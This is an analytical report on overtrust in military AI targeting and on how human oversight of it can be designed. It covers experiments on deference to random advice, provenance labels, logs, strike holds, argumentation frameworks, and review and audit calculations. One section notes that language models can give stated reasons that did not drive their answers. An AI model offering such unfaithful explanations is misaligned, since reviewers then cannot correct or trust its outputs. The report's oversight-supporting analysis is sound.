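People deferred to the machine far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played a drone operator and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, the participant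 answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It told people that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was worthless. The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. They reversed their decision to fire or hold back about as often. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

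In the second experiment, people's first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 41.3% of the time. That is worse than guessing, because a machine that disagrees at random with people who are right 65% of the time is wrong in 65% of those disagreements.

Participants would have found it hard to notice that the robot's advice was random. They never learned which answers had been right, so they could judge the robot only by how often it disagreed with them. In the first experiment, participants were right 72% of the time, so an adviser with 90% accuracy would have disagreed with them in about 4 of the 12 rounds. The random robot disagreed in 6, a difference few people would notice without keeping count.

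Uncertainty seems to explain much of the deference. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the second, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since a machine that showed its opinion only as text still changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements. People were also somewhat less willing to change their answer if it was "civilian" than if it was "enemy".

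These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the aircraft experiments. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the switching rates for aircraft cover all rounds with advice, including many in which the adviser agreed. People in the drone task also had only their memory of a symbol to rely on, whereas an intelligence officer who doubts a target can usually look something up. Holbrook's team stresses that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, but it is a good model of the position of someone who must approve an output with no evidence of her own.

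### Why people check accurate systems less

A more accurate system can lead people to make more errors of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when the system is nearly always right.

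A more accurate system can lose its benefit if staff check its advice less often. Suppose one system makes 1,000 nominations and is right about 90% of them. Staff don't trust it, so they check nine in ten and catch every error in the ones they check. Of the 100 wrong nominations, 10 reach the commander. A new system also makes 1,000 nominations and is right about 98% of them, but staff gradually relax until they check only one in five. Of its 20 wrong nominations, 16 reach the commander, six more than with the old system.

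Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Staff saved 700 checks in this example, which might well justify 6 extra errors for supply orders but probably not for air strikes. Because of the paradox, a force also can't assume its people will keep catching errors at the rate they did in trials of an earlier, worse system. None of the experiments on aircraft or drones tested this, because participants had no chance to learn how accurate their adviser was.

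### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Cadets in another study didn't always act in line with their stated opinions of AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths, to saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths.

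The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. About half the cadets moved towards that option, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others in the robot group agreed, but the robot group as a whole moved as much as the group with a human adviser. Fewer than one in ten of the cadets' explanations mentioned simply following the adviser. Some cadets may have absorbed the adviser's argument without noticing, or found it convincing whether it came from a robot or a human.

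The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so this isn't evidence of automation bias. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some people may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked them twice.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach senior officers. Lushenko varied the features of hypothetical AI systems and found that officers trusted them more when their purpose was non-lethal, when they were precise and under some human control, and when they were subject to international oversight. He considers this evidence against the view that service members defer uncritically to machines, and cites similar attitudes among senior British officers in a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues. His earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), also describes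 American service members as doubtful about working with AI in a major war, though it may draw on the same survey.

These answers are about trust in general, and an officer with sensible views might still accept a wrong nomination at the end of a long shift. The West Point results show a similar gap between stated views and behavior. Cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. Yet cadets followed advice from algorithms about as often as advice from human analysts.

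### Committing to an answer first

In the aircraft, drone and moral experiments, people wrote down their own answer before seeing the machine's, so they had something to compare it with. Many still changed their minds. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't measure how much answering first helped. In real targeting, the label is often already on the image when an analyst opens it. The analyst may never form an independent opinion, and so could rely on the system more than people did in these experiments.

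Buçinca and colleagues had people plan healthy meals with AI advice and found that "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they rely on advice, for example by requiring them to deliberate first or by showing the advice only when they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite this study and suggest that the method might work for decisions about force, but they didn't test it.

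Committing to an answer first also helps less if the machine has already shaped the person's judgement. In the civilian experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its errors after the help stopped, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has used a targeting model for a year might write down the model's answer as her own. A force could reduce that risk by having her practise without the model on cases with known answers.

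### Giving reasons and hearing the other side

People who have to explain a decision may feel more responsible for it. In a 1992 study described in The Conversation, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that people working with computers can come to see themselves as unaccountable for the results. Requiring people to write down a reason might counteract this, though they can also invent one after deciding.

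The only military evidence on this question is weak. Cadets in the moral experiment had to explain their choices after each piece of advice, and about half still changed their choices at first. Because every cadet had to explain, it is unknown whether more would have changed their choices without that requirement.

An opposing argument had a much clearer effect. After the first round, the adviser switched to recommending the option with the fewest civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again. About two-thirds of all the cadets finished where they had started, and all but one of the rest finished closer to protecting civilians. Tossell and colleagues conclude that systems should present competing values together. But every cadet heard the arguments in the same order, and the second was closer to what most of them had believed at the start. A commander who hears the case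 for and against a nomination might also be swayed by whichever comes last.

### Training and knowing the system's errors

Training has the most encouraging evidence, though none of these studies randomly assigned soldiers to receive it. The cadets' low error rate is consistent with training being effective. The curve for the 9,000 adults suggests that very short courses could teach soldiers enough to feel confident in a system but not enough to doubt it. Training in the underlying task may also help, because people who can recognise an aircraft themselves have less need to rely on the machine. Among those adults, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time when an algorithm advised them, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

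There is stronger support for telling people how well a system has been tested, because Kahn and colleagues varied this information at random among the cadets themselves. Cadets followed advisers still in testing about half as often as well-tested ones. This is the clearest case here of a simple measure changing future officers' behaviour, although it made them more cautious about good advice as well as bad.

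General warnings look less promising. Holbrook's robot told everyone that it was fallible, and most people deferred to it anyway, though the experiment had no comparison group without the warning. Information about particular weaknesses, such as poor results with rented buildings, might work better because analysts would know which outputs to doubt, but none of these experiments tested this.

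## How can a system be designed so that its output can be challenged?

An analyst who knows where a system tends to go wrong still needs a way to check a particular output and act on what she finds. Much of this is ordinary software engineering, such as storing dates and keeping old versions. Deciding how far a good objection should change the result is harder, and researchers have developed a kind of arithmetic for arguments intended to calculate this.

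### Provenance labels

Provenance is the record of where an output's data came from, how old they are and what people or software did to them. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a military system with six layers. The first layer rates each source's reliability and attaches the provenance before any model uses the data. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) want each argument a system produces to point to the exact passage it came from. With such a pointer, the officer who doubts the warehouse nomination could open the tenancy record and see that it is 14 months old.

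The label is useless if it disappears when someone reformats the text. In the Chinese ship case, reformatting hid the fact that a claim came from a chatbot. Developers can make this less likely by storing the label with each claim and having every program that produces a report copy both. People may still lose the label when they retype a claim or read it over the radio, so a claim that arrives without one should appear as "source unknown". Readers may take a blank space to mean that someone has checked the claim.

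A system can give some information about a secret source without identifying it. The label "one human source, 14 months old" gives a lawyer or an ally more information than "HUMINT" alone. But a pointer to a source passage shows only that the passage exists, not that it is true or supports the claim.

### Warnings about old data

Palantir changed Maven after the Minab strike so that it now flags inconsistent intelligence. A useful warning about the age of intelligence needs two dates, one for the last edit and one for the last time anybody confirmed the fact. With only the edit date, a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street name makes a ten-year-old classification look new. An analyst who sees that nobody has confirmed a building's use since 2016 has a specific reason to ask for a recent picture.

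The right age limit for a record depends on how quickly the fact in it can change. A bridge stays where it is for decades, a tenant can leave within a month, and a lorry can drive off in a minute. A single limit of one year would flag bridge records that are still correct and miss lorry records that are out of date. If the software flags 700 records out of 1,000, staff will soon learn to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

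Staff may also take the lack of a warning to mean that the record is sound, as some reportedly did before Minab. The screen could prevent this by showing a status for every record, such as "use confirmed by image, 3 February" or "use not confirmed since 2016".

### Rerunning the model and comparing models

The officer in the warehouse case corrected the tenant information, ran the model again and saw the score fall from 0.92 to 0.35. This result persuades a reviewer only if nothing else changed. If the supplier had updated the model between the two runs, the update might have caused the drop. Wei and Shu therefore want armed forces to be able to "pin" a model, keeping a fixed version in use until they choose to replace it.

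A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the officer would need to run both the old and the corrected record several times. If ten runs with the old record give scores between 0.88 and 0.94, and ten with the corrected one give 0.30 to 0.41, the correction clearly affects the score. If the ranges overlap a lot, a different score from a single rerun is only weak evidence that the correction had an effect.

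Someone who wants a particular answer can keep changing inputs and rerunning the model until it gives that answer. The system should save every rerun, including those the objector doesn't submit, and ask for a source for each changed value. Rerunning doesn't help when the model has no field for the fact the objector wants to add.

The screen could also show an officer that only 62 of 100 equally good models mark the warehouse as military, which would give the officer a ground for objecting. Agreement among the models is less informative, because all 100 may rely on the same outdated record. It may also discourage people who correctly disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, measured how often people kept a correct answer when the AIs' advice was wrong, and recorded whether they said they had felt pressured or confused. A force should measure the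 same things before it shows a commander that "97 of 100 models agree".

### Logs

Wei and Shu's final layer logs the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that applied, what people did and what happened afterwards. If such a log had existed for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, investigators could have found out whether a model had marked the parked car.

The log should also save what each person saw and the input data, since databases change. A commander may have seen only a score even though the system held the date of the tenancy record. If staff can search the log by record, then when one record is proved wrong, they can find every other nomination that relied on it.

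A log is much less useful if the model no longer exists, because an investigator can read the prompt but can't rerun it. People may also write less in the log if they expect superiors to use it against them. Staff who fear a reprimand like Petrov's will probably raise doubts by telephone instead, where reviewers can't find what was said.

### A hold on one action

A hold stops one nomination while a dispute is open and leaves the rest of the platform running. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence, and the lower one is enough to place a hold because a hold only opens a review.

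An objector's hold on a strike has to apply to the building, not just to one entry on a list, because the same coordinates may go forward on another list. The hold also has to reach the unit that will carry out the strike. Changing the colour of a pin on a map won't stop the strike once the mission file has left the platform, so the objector should be able to see whether the unit has confirmed the hold.

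The designers must also decide what happens if the hold expires before anyone has ruled on the objection. If the strike then goes ahead, a reviewer can defeat any objection by not reading it. If the hold lasts until someone rules, an objector can block a strike indefinitely by raising one doubt after another. A reasonable compromise is to send the dispute to the commander after a fixed time and hold the strike until the commander explicitly decides. This works only where waiting isn't itself dangerous and where a person must act before anything happens, as Wei and Shu require for every consequential action.

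### Computational argumentation

These features help someone show that an output may be wrong, but they don't determine how much weight the objection deserves. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI research that represents a dispute as a network of claims and calculates how strong each claim is after accounting for the others.

The version most relevant here is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It has four parts: a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a list of which support which, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before anyone has considered the others. A rule then turns base scores into final strengths. Researchers often use one called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016 and which *Neurosymbolic Learning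 for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out compactly. For a claim with base score b, total support s and total attack a:

- If s is greater than a, the result is b + (1 − b)(s − a).
- If a is greater than s, the result is b − b(a − s).
- If they are equal, the result is b.

Support moves the claim's score part of the way from its base score towards 1, and attack moves it part of the way towards 0, so the score always stays between 0 and 1.

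Suppose the claim is that the warehouse is in military use, and the force nominates a site only if the claim's strength is at least 0.7. Nobody favours either answer at the start, so the claim starts at b = 0.5. The tenancy record supports the claim with a strength of 0.8. A photograph showing no military vehicles attacks it with a strength of 0.3, which is low because the vehicles could be indoors. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, which is above 0.7, so the warehouse stays on the list.

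The officer now presents the food wholesaler's new lease, which raises the total attack to 0.9. Attack exceeds support, so the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the warehouse comes off the list. Weaker evidence would also have been enough, because the claim stays at 0.7 or above only if support exceeds attack by at least 0.4. With support at 0.8, any attack above 0.4 brings the claim below the threshold.

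These strengths are not probabilities, so a result of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such warehouses are in military use. A commander who reads it that way could make a serious mistake.

### Several arguments at once

When several arguments attack a claim, DF-QuAD combines their strengths by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results and subtracting the product from 1. It combines supporting arguments the same way. If the photograph has a strength of 0.3 and the lease 0.86, the total attack is 1 − (0.7 × 0.14), or about 0.9, as in the example.

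Arguments can also attack other arguments, in which case the calculation starts at the outer edge of the network and works inwards. Suppose the officer has no lease but points out that the tenancy record is 14 months old, an argument with a strength of 0.75. The record's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The claim now has support of 0.2 and attack of 0.3 from the photograph, so its strength is 0.45, the same as if the officer had produced strong new evidence.

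The combination rule treats every argument as new information. Three attacking arguments of 0.3 together give 0.66, even if all three are copies of one informant's report. Ten supporting arguments of 0.2 give 0.89. A system that searches thousands of documents will find many repetitions, so it needs good provenance labels to detect them before it combines the arguments.

The rule can also hide a serious dispute. If strong arguments on both sides raise support to 0.99 and attack to 0.97, the result is 0.51, almost the same as with no evidence. A commander should treat those two situations very differently, which is a good reason to show the arguments as well as the final number.

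### Changing the weights

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) applies this method to language models. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score. DF-QuAD then works out whether to accept the claim. Someone who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the program recalculates the result.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) lets people change the links instead. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies an argument's strength before it reaches the claim. The user states the result they want, and an algorithm looks for weights that produce it. It makes a tiny change to each weight in turn, measures how far the result moves, adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats. These measurements also show the user which links matter most.

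The algorithm always succeeded in tests on randomly generated networks. It took less than 1.5 seconds on average for networks of 10 to 100 arguments, and at most 12.5 seconds for much denser ones. But success meant reaching the requested score, and Yin and colleagues prove that any score between the lowest and highest possible can be reached. In the warehouse case with the new lease, that range is 0.05 to 0.90. A commander who wants to strike could reduce the lease's weight from 1 to 0.16, which would return the claim's score to 0.70.

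The running example is a film recommendation, where this freedom makes sense because a viewer who cares little about acting should get different suggestions. But a commander's preferences don't determine whether a building is a warehouse or a depot. For target nominations, measuring which links matter is the more useful part of the method, because an objector can then concentrate on those links.

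### ArgEval

If an officer corrects only the warehouse's own network, the system may make the same mistake about the next rented building. ArgEval, the system Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, is meant to carry corrections over to later cases. A language model reads the policy documents for a type of decision, lists the options and builds one general network of arguments for each. Each argument has a condition for when it applies. For each case, the model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores what remains.

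In a military version, one argument might be that a tenancy record shows an army tenant, provided the record is less than six months old. Adding that condition after the warehouse dispute would change the result for every building with an old record.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They gave it four clinical guidelines and 360 invented patients, one for each combination of age, genetic test result, general health, tumour location and sex. They compared its scores for nine treatments per patient with 3,240 labels from rules that a clinical oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of the labels. The two language models it used matched 86% and 88% when asked for a score without ArgEval.

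They then corrected a single case, an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system had ranked a long course of radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. They made small changes to the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the model would recognise when surgery was unsuitable. The match rate across all patients rose from 80% to 88%, or about 250 more matching labels.

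This is a large improvement from one case, but the design of the test contributed to it. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus and half were 75 or 85, so the corrections applied to a large share of the data. Assessments of real buildings probably have fewer errors in common. The match rate is also a lenient measure, because the ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" overlap and a score of exactly 0.5 falls within all three. A separate measure of whether the treatments were in the right order rose only from 0.965 to 0.978.

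ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the labels, depending on the language model, the depth of the network and two other settings. Dejl and colleagues could see which version was best because they had the labels. A force using such a system for targeting would often not learn the right answers, so it could end up with a poor version without realising it.

A lasting correction also spreads any mistake in it. If an officer is wrong about tenancy records, her change would weaken sound nominations everywhere. A force could let her correct a single case immediately but require a second person to test any change to the general network against past cases before it takes effect.

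### Evaluative AI

In all these systems, an objector is still arguing against a machine's answer. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend anything. It helps to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, and the person chooses a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. For the warehouse, the hypotheses might be an army depot, a food wholesaler and an empty building. The officer could ask what evidence favours the wholesaler over the depot without having to contradict a score of 0.92.

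*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar tool for intelligence analysts. Its reports give a conclusion and its probability, the main arguments on each side, the assumptions, and the missing information that might improve the answer. The missing information is especially useful to a challenger because it shows her what to look for.

Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for competing hypotheses took about as long as people who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also did better on the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed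 to think much as people do with ordinary AI advice. Showing people evidence for competing hypotheses evidently doesn't make them read it, and a commander with about a minute per target may read less of it than a volunteer in an experiment.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using argument networks to rank the hypotheses. One of their principles for a good ranking is that extra evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its position. They also want users to be able to dispute the evidence, the scores and the ranking itself. They say that the ranking isn't a final decision, but a hurried user may well treat the first item as a recommendation, which Miller wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether existing scoring rules keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

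### Are the scores arbitrary?

In ArgEval, a language model generates each base score directly, so nobody measured the 0.8 for the tenancy record. Dejl and colleagues chose this method because earlier research found that it worked better than more complicated ones, but that doesn't give any particular score a meaning. A precise result calculated from unmeasured scores can look more scientific than an officer's plain statement that the lease has ended.

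One reply is that people and models already weigh evidence this way without writing it down, and that an officer can dispute a score of 0.8 only if she can see it. This is a fair argument for showing the scores, but it doesn't justify relying on them.

The exact score often doesn't matter. In the warehouse example, the photograph already attacks the claim with a strength of 0.3, so the lease needs a strength of only about 0.14 to bring the claim below 0.7. The commander and the officer may disagree about whether the signed lease deserves 0.5 or 0.9, but hardly anyone would give it less than 0.14. The software could display this tipping point beside each argument. If the tipping point were 0.85, the decision would depend on a number nobody can justify, and the force should look for more evidence.

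A force could also set scores for types of source before any dispute, using records of how often such sources had been right. This would stop people from choosing a score to get the result they want. The final strength still wouldn't be a probability, because DF-QuAD doesn't follow the rules of probability.

### Stated reasons and real reasons

Language models can generate plausible reasons that had little to do with how they produced their answers. Dejl and colleagues cite research showing that the step-by-step reasoning models generate can omit factors that influenced the result. An officer could refute every reason in such an explanation without changing the recommendation.

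Argument networks partly solve the problem of making a system's output open to challenge. The program calculates the result only from the network, so removing an argument removes its effect. Any system that is supposed to show its reasons can be tested by deleting the most important one and checking whether the result can change. A legal justification that a language model drafts after ranking a target would fail this test, because the ranking does not depend on it.

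But the network doesn't show why the model chose those arguments or scores. If the model gave the tenancy record 0.8 because of the owner's ethnicity, the officer would see only the 0.8. To detect this, she would have to rebuild the network with a different name and compare the scores. Dejl and colleagues included each patient's sex in their test data partly for a similar reason, since sex should normally make no difference to treatment.

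The model may also add reasons that no person gave. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a system for analysing debates in which several copies of one language model each argue from the perspective of a different speaker. Each copy uses what its speaker said, but may add reasons from the model's own knowledge. If a headquarters used this system on a planning meeting, the record could attribute to the intelligence officer an argument she never made. The copies also share many of the model's errors, so they aren't independent advisers.

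### What suppliers withhold

Companies may refuse to reveal a model's training data, its hidden instructions or the reasons for an update. The force then has to rely on the supplier's documents and may be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed or changed an output, a problem Wei and Shu call "audit asymmetry". They also warn that a supplier can alter a model's errors through an update, or withdraw the model. They recommend that the state own the parts of the system that route tasks, keep logs, apply restrictions and authorise action, and treat commercial models as replaceable components.

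This would protect some features better than others. A force can attach provenance labels, record prompts and place holds without knowing how a model works internally. Rerunning a model requires access to the same version, which a contract can guarantee. Showing how the outputs of 100 equally good models differ is harder, because only the developer can train them by the same process. A force could compare models from rival suppliers instead. The error bound that Freiesleben and colleagues derive wouldn't apply to these models, but conflicting outputs would still be a good reason to look again.

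Wei and Shu's own proposal has a similar weakness. They keep the internal methods of their framework secret and publish only what it should do, so readers can't check whether those methods would work. They describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment.

### Tests in defence

No published study has tested DF-QuAD, ArgEval or evaluative AI in military targeting. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a defence test. The researchers, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Ministry of Defence, developed CISpaces, which helps intelligence analysts connect evidence to competing hypotheses and records where the evidence came from. Analysts who evaluated it thought its methods would be useful in their daily work. Their opinion is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that CISpaces helps analysts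 catch more false outputs.

There is hardly more public evidence for the basic features, including Maven's new check. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that even in civilian work, researchers don't yet know whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments is faster than working independently.

A force could use an exercise to test fairly cheaply whether a feature such as confirmation dates or a rerun button helps staff challenge a system's output. It could place 50 known errors among 1,000 invented target folders and give the feature to only half the staff. It could then compare how many errors each half corrected, how many sound nominations they wrongly removed, and how many minutes they spent.

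## How can challenges be built into a trust model?

A force can measure how often its staff correct a system's outputs by running an exercise with planted errors. In a real operation, it still has to decide which outputs to review and how far to rely on the system given the results of those reviews. A trust model is an explicit rule for making these decisions. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or describe the war with Iran.

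### When a review is worthwhile

Reviewing an output takes time and can introduce mistakes. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a review finds the error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong output. Let D be the loss from the delay, f the chance that the review overturns a correct output, and M the loss from doing so.

Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is D + p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·f·M, because the review takes time, misses some errors and removes some sound outputs. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss, which happens when

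p·q·L > D + (1 − p)·f·M

Suppose p = 0.05, q = 0.6, f = 0.02, D = 1 and M = 10. If acting on a wrong output causes a loss of 100, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.19, so the force should review the output. If the loss is only 30, the left side falls to 0.9 and the review isn't worthwhile. The two sides are equal at a loss of about 40.

An objection changes the sum because it changes p. Suppose the output with a loss of 30 is a supply order that a depot clerk disputes with evidence. If half of such objections are right, p is 0.5, so the left side is 9 and the right side is 1.1. A force could therefore let most supply orders through without review and still review every one that someone disputes with evidence.

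The choice of reviewer matters as much as the stakes. A reviewer who sees only the screen that the objector saw might find one error in ten (q = 0.1). The left side is then 0.5 even when the loss is 100, so the review does more harm than good. The reviewer needs another source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the town.

The rule somewhat undervalues reviews because it counts only the output under review. If an old tenancy record supports five nominations, a reviewer who corrects it while checking one warehouse may prevent errors in the other four.

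### The duty to verify

A force can't use this sum to decide whether to obey the law. Suppose a commander cares little about the people in the warehouse and sets L at 30. By this calculation, he should skip the review, but Article 57 still requires him to do everything feasible to verify the target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that feasible precautions must precede each attack, so a good average across a campaign is not enough.

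According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), the law sets no fixed numerical threshold, and what counts as feasible depends on the means available, so new tools can extend the duty. A force that has a button to rerun the model on corrected data will find it harder to argue that doing so wasn't feasible.

The sum is still useful for decisions other than attacks, and for choosing which targets get more scrutiny than the law requires. It can never justify less scrutiny than the legal minimum.

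People should also be able to dispute the values that go into the model. L and M are moral and political judgements, and whoever sets them largely determines which outputs are reviewed. American practice already includes a similar figure, the non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A legal adviser who thinks such a threshold is too high can object weeks before the operation, when there is no urgent decision to make about a particular building.

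### The case for speed

Several military writers think that human review is a poor safeguard in fast combat. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people become less effective at fixing errors in a crisis, when information is incomplete and hesitation does more harm. A September article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, similarly warns that human delays can badly weaken a whole AI-enabled system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can defeat the purpose of delegating the work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*,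 2026).

They are right about some targets. If a missile launcher has a 30% chance of firing at a town during a ten-minute review, and the harm from that attack is valued at 200, the delay alone adds an expected harm of 60. With the other values unchanged, the review would be worthwhile only if the harm from a mistaken strike were valued at more than about 2,000.

Faster targeting with AI has not clearly made war safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars into the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that AI caused the harm, since the campaign may have changed in other ways, but it counts against assuming that faster targeting is more precise.

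### How many reviewers?

Reviewing the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day one after another would have left about 86 seconds for each. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, concludes that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at that pace, although reviewers working in parallel could spend longer on each target.

Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for 20 minutes would take 333 hours, which over a 24-hour period means about 14 reviewers working at any moment. The force would need some spare capacity, because with exactly 14 a queue would build up whenever several hard cases arrived together. Three shifts of 20 reviewers would require 60 people. Adding them to Probasco's cell of 20, which matched one of more than 2,000, would make a cell of only 80. The cells of 20 and 2,000 didn't do identical work, but the comparison suggests that a force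 could staff the reviews with a small part of the labour it has saved.

The first day was also unusually busy. American officials said Maven had helped to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. If about half of those were struck on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 targets each, which would be enough work for about five reviewers.

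It is harder to add commanders than reviewers. If staff dispute 40 of the 1,000 nominations and the commander spends five minutes on each, the disputes take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of the commander's day. The force could let deputies decide the clear cases, or postpone some of the targets. The estimate of 20 minutes per review also depends on the reviewer being able to open the sources without requesting them from another headquarters.

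### Planned and urgent targets

Staff can check long-known buildings before the order comes, as they could have done at Minab. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are such buildings, reviewing them takes 300 hours of work, or just over nine days for four people working eight hours a day. On the day of the order, staff would only need to check what had changed since the review. The need for speed is therefore a weak excuse for leaving planned targets unreviewed.

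The other 100 might be launchers or vehicles that appear during the operation and soon leave. People have to challenge the rules for these before the operation begins, as they do for automated air defence. According to War on the Rocks, such defences fire only within parameters that a person has set in advance. Suppose a battery may fire at anything that flies below a certain height and approaches faster than a certain speed. An air traffic officer could point out a week before the operation that airliners landing nearby fit that description.

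The same approach works for software that only gives advice. A force could bar the system from nominating a building for an urgent strike unless someone has confirmed the building's use within the past day. An officer who sees an older date can then raise an objection that takes seconds to check. Reviewers should still examine urgent strikes afterwards, because the errors they find are reasons to change the rules.

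Staff in a hurry could avoid review by labelling every target urgent. The force should record who applied the label and why, and check some cases later. If the share of urgent targets jumps from 10% to 60% with no change in the enemy's behaviour, staff are probably using the label to avoid review.

### What few challenges can hide

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. Staff challenge 40 of them, and reviewers find that 20 are wrong. If nobody checks the other 960, the system seems to have an error rate of 2%.

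An auditor now picks 100 of the 960 unchallenged outputs at random, checks them thoroughly and finds 6 wrong. At that rate, about 58 of the 960 are wrong. Adding the 20 that staff caught gives about 78 errors, or 7.8%. That is almost four times the error rate found through challenges alone, and it means staff caught only about a quarter of the errors.

In general, if staff challenge C of N outputs and c prove wrong, and an audit of n unchallenged outputs finds k wrong, then

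estimated error rate = (c + (k/n)·(N − C)) / N

An audit of 100 outputs gives only a rough estimate of the overall error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%, so staff caught somewhere between a seventh and a half of the errors. Even 4% is twice the error rate that the challenges implied.

The difference affects whether the force should keep reviewing decisions routinely. With p = 0.02 and a loss of 100, the two sides of the review rule are almost equal, at about 1.2 each, and a busy commander could reasonably stop routine reviews. With p = 0.078, the left side rises to nearly 4.7, so reviews are clearly worthwhile.

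A trust model that relies on the number of successful challenges can create a feedback loop. Automation bias leads staff to object less, the drop in successful challenges makes the software look more accurate, and the force relaxes its checks. For example, two headquarters might each receive 1,000 outputs from the same software. One disputes 80 and finds 40 errors, while the other disputes 4 and finds 2. By that count, the software appears to make one-twentieth as many errors at the second headquarters, where staff hardly check it.

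### Audits and records

The trust model needs audits of randomly chosen AI outputs, since staff who pick the sample themselves will tend to choose cases they have time for or already understand. It also helps if the auditor doesn't know which outputs were challenged, and so can't simply agree with a colleague. Audits are most valuable before a strike, because they can still prevent it and because the strike may bury the evidence.

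Sometimes the auditor won't be able to establish whether an output was right. If the auditor checks 100 unchallenged outputs and finds 6 wrong, 84 right and 10 unclear, their error rate is between 6% and 16%. Counting the unclear outputs as correct would make the system look better than the evidence supports.

Audits can also justify more trust. If an auditor checks 150 random outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of cases checked. The force could then spend less time on routine reviews, but it would have to begin a new record after a major update because the old results describe a different model.

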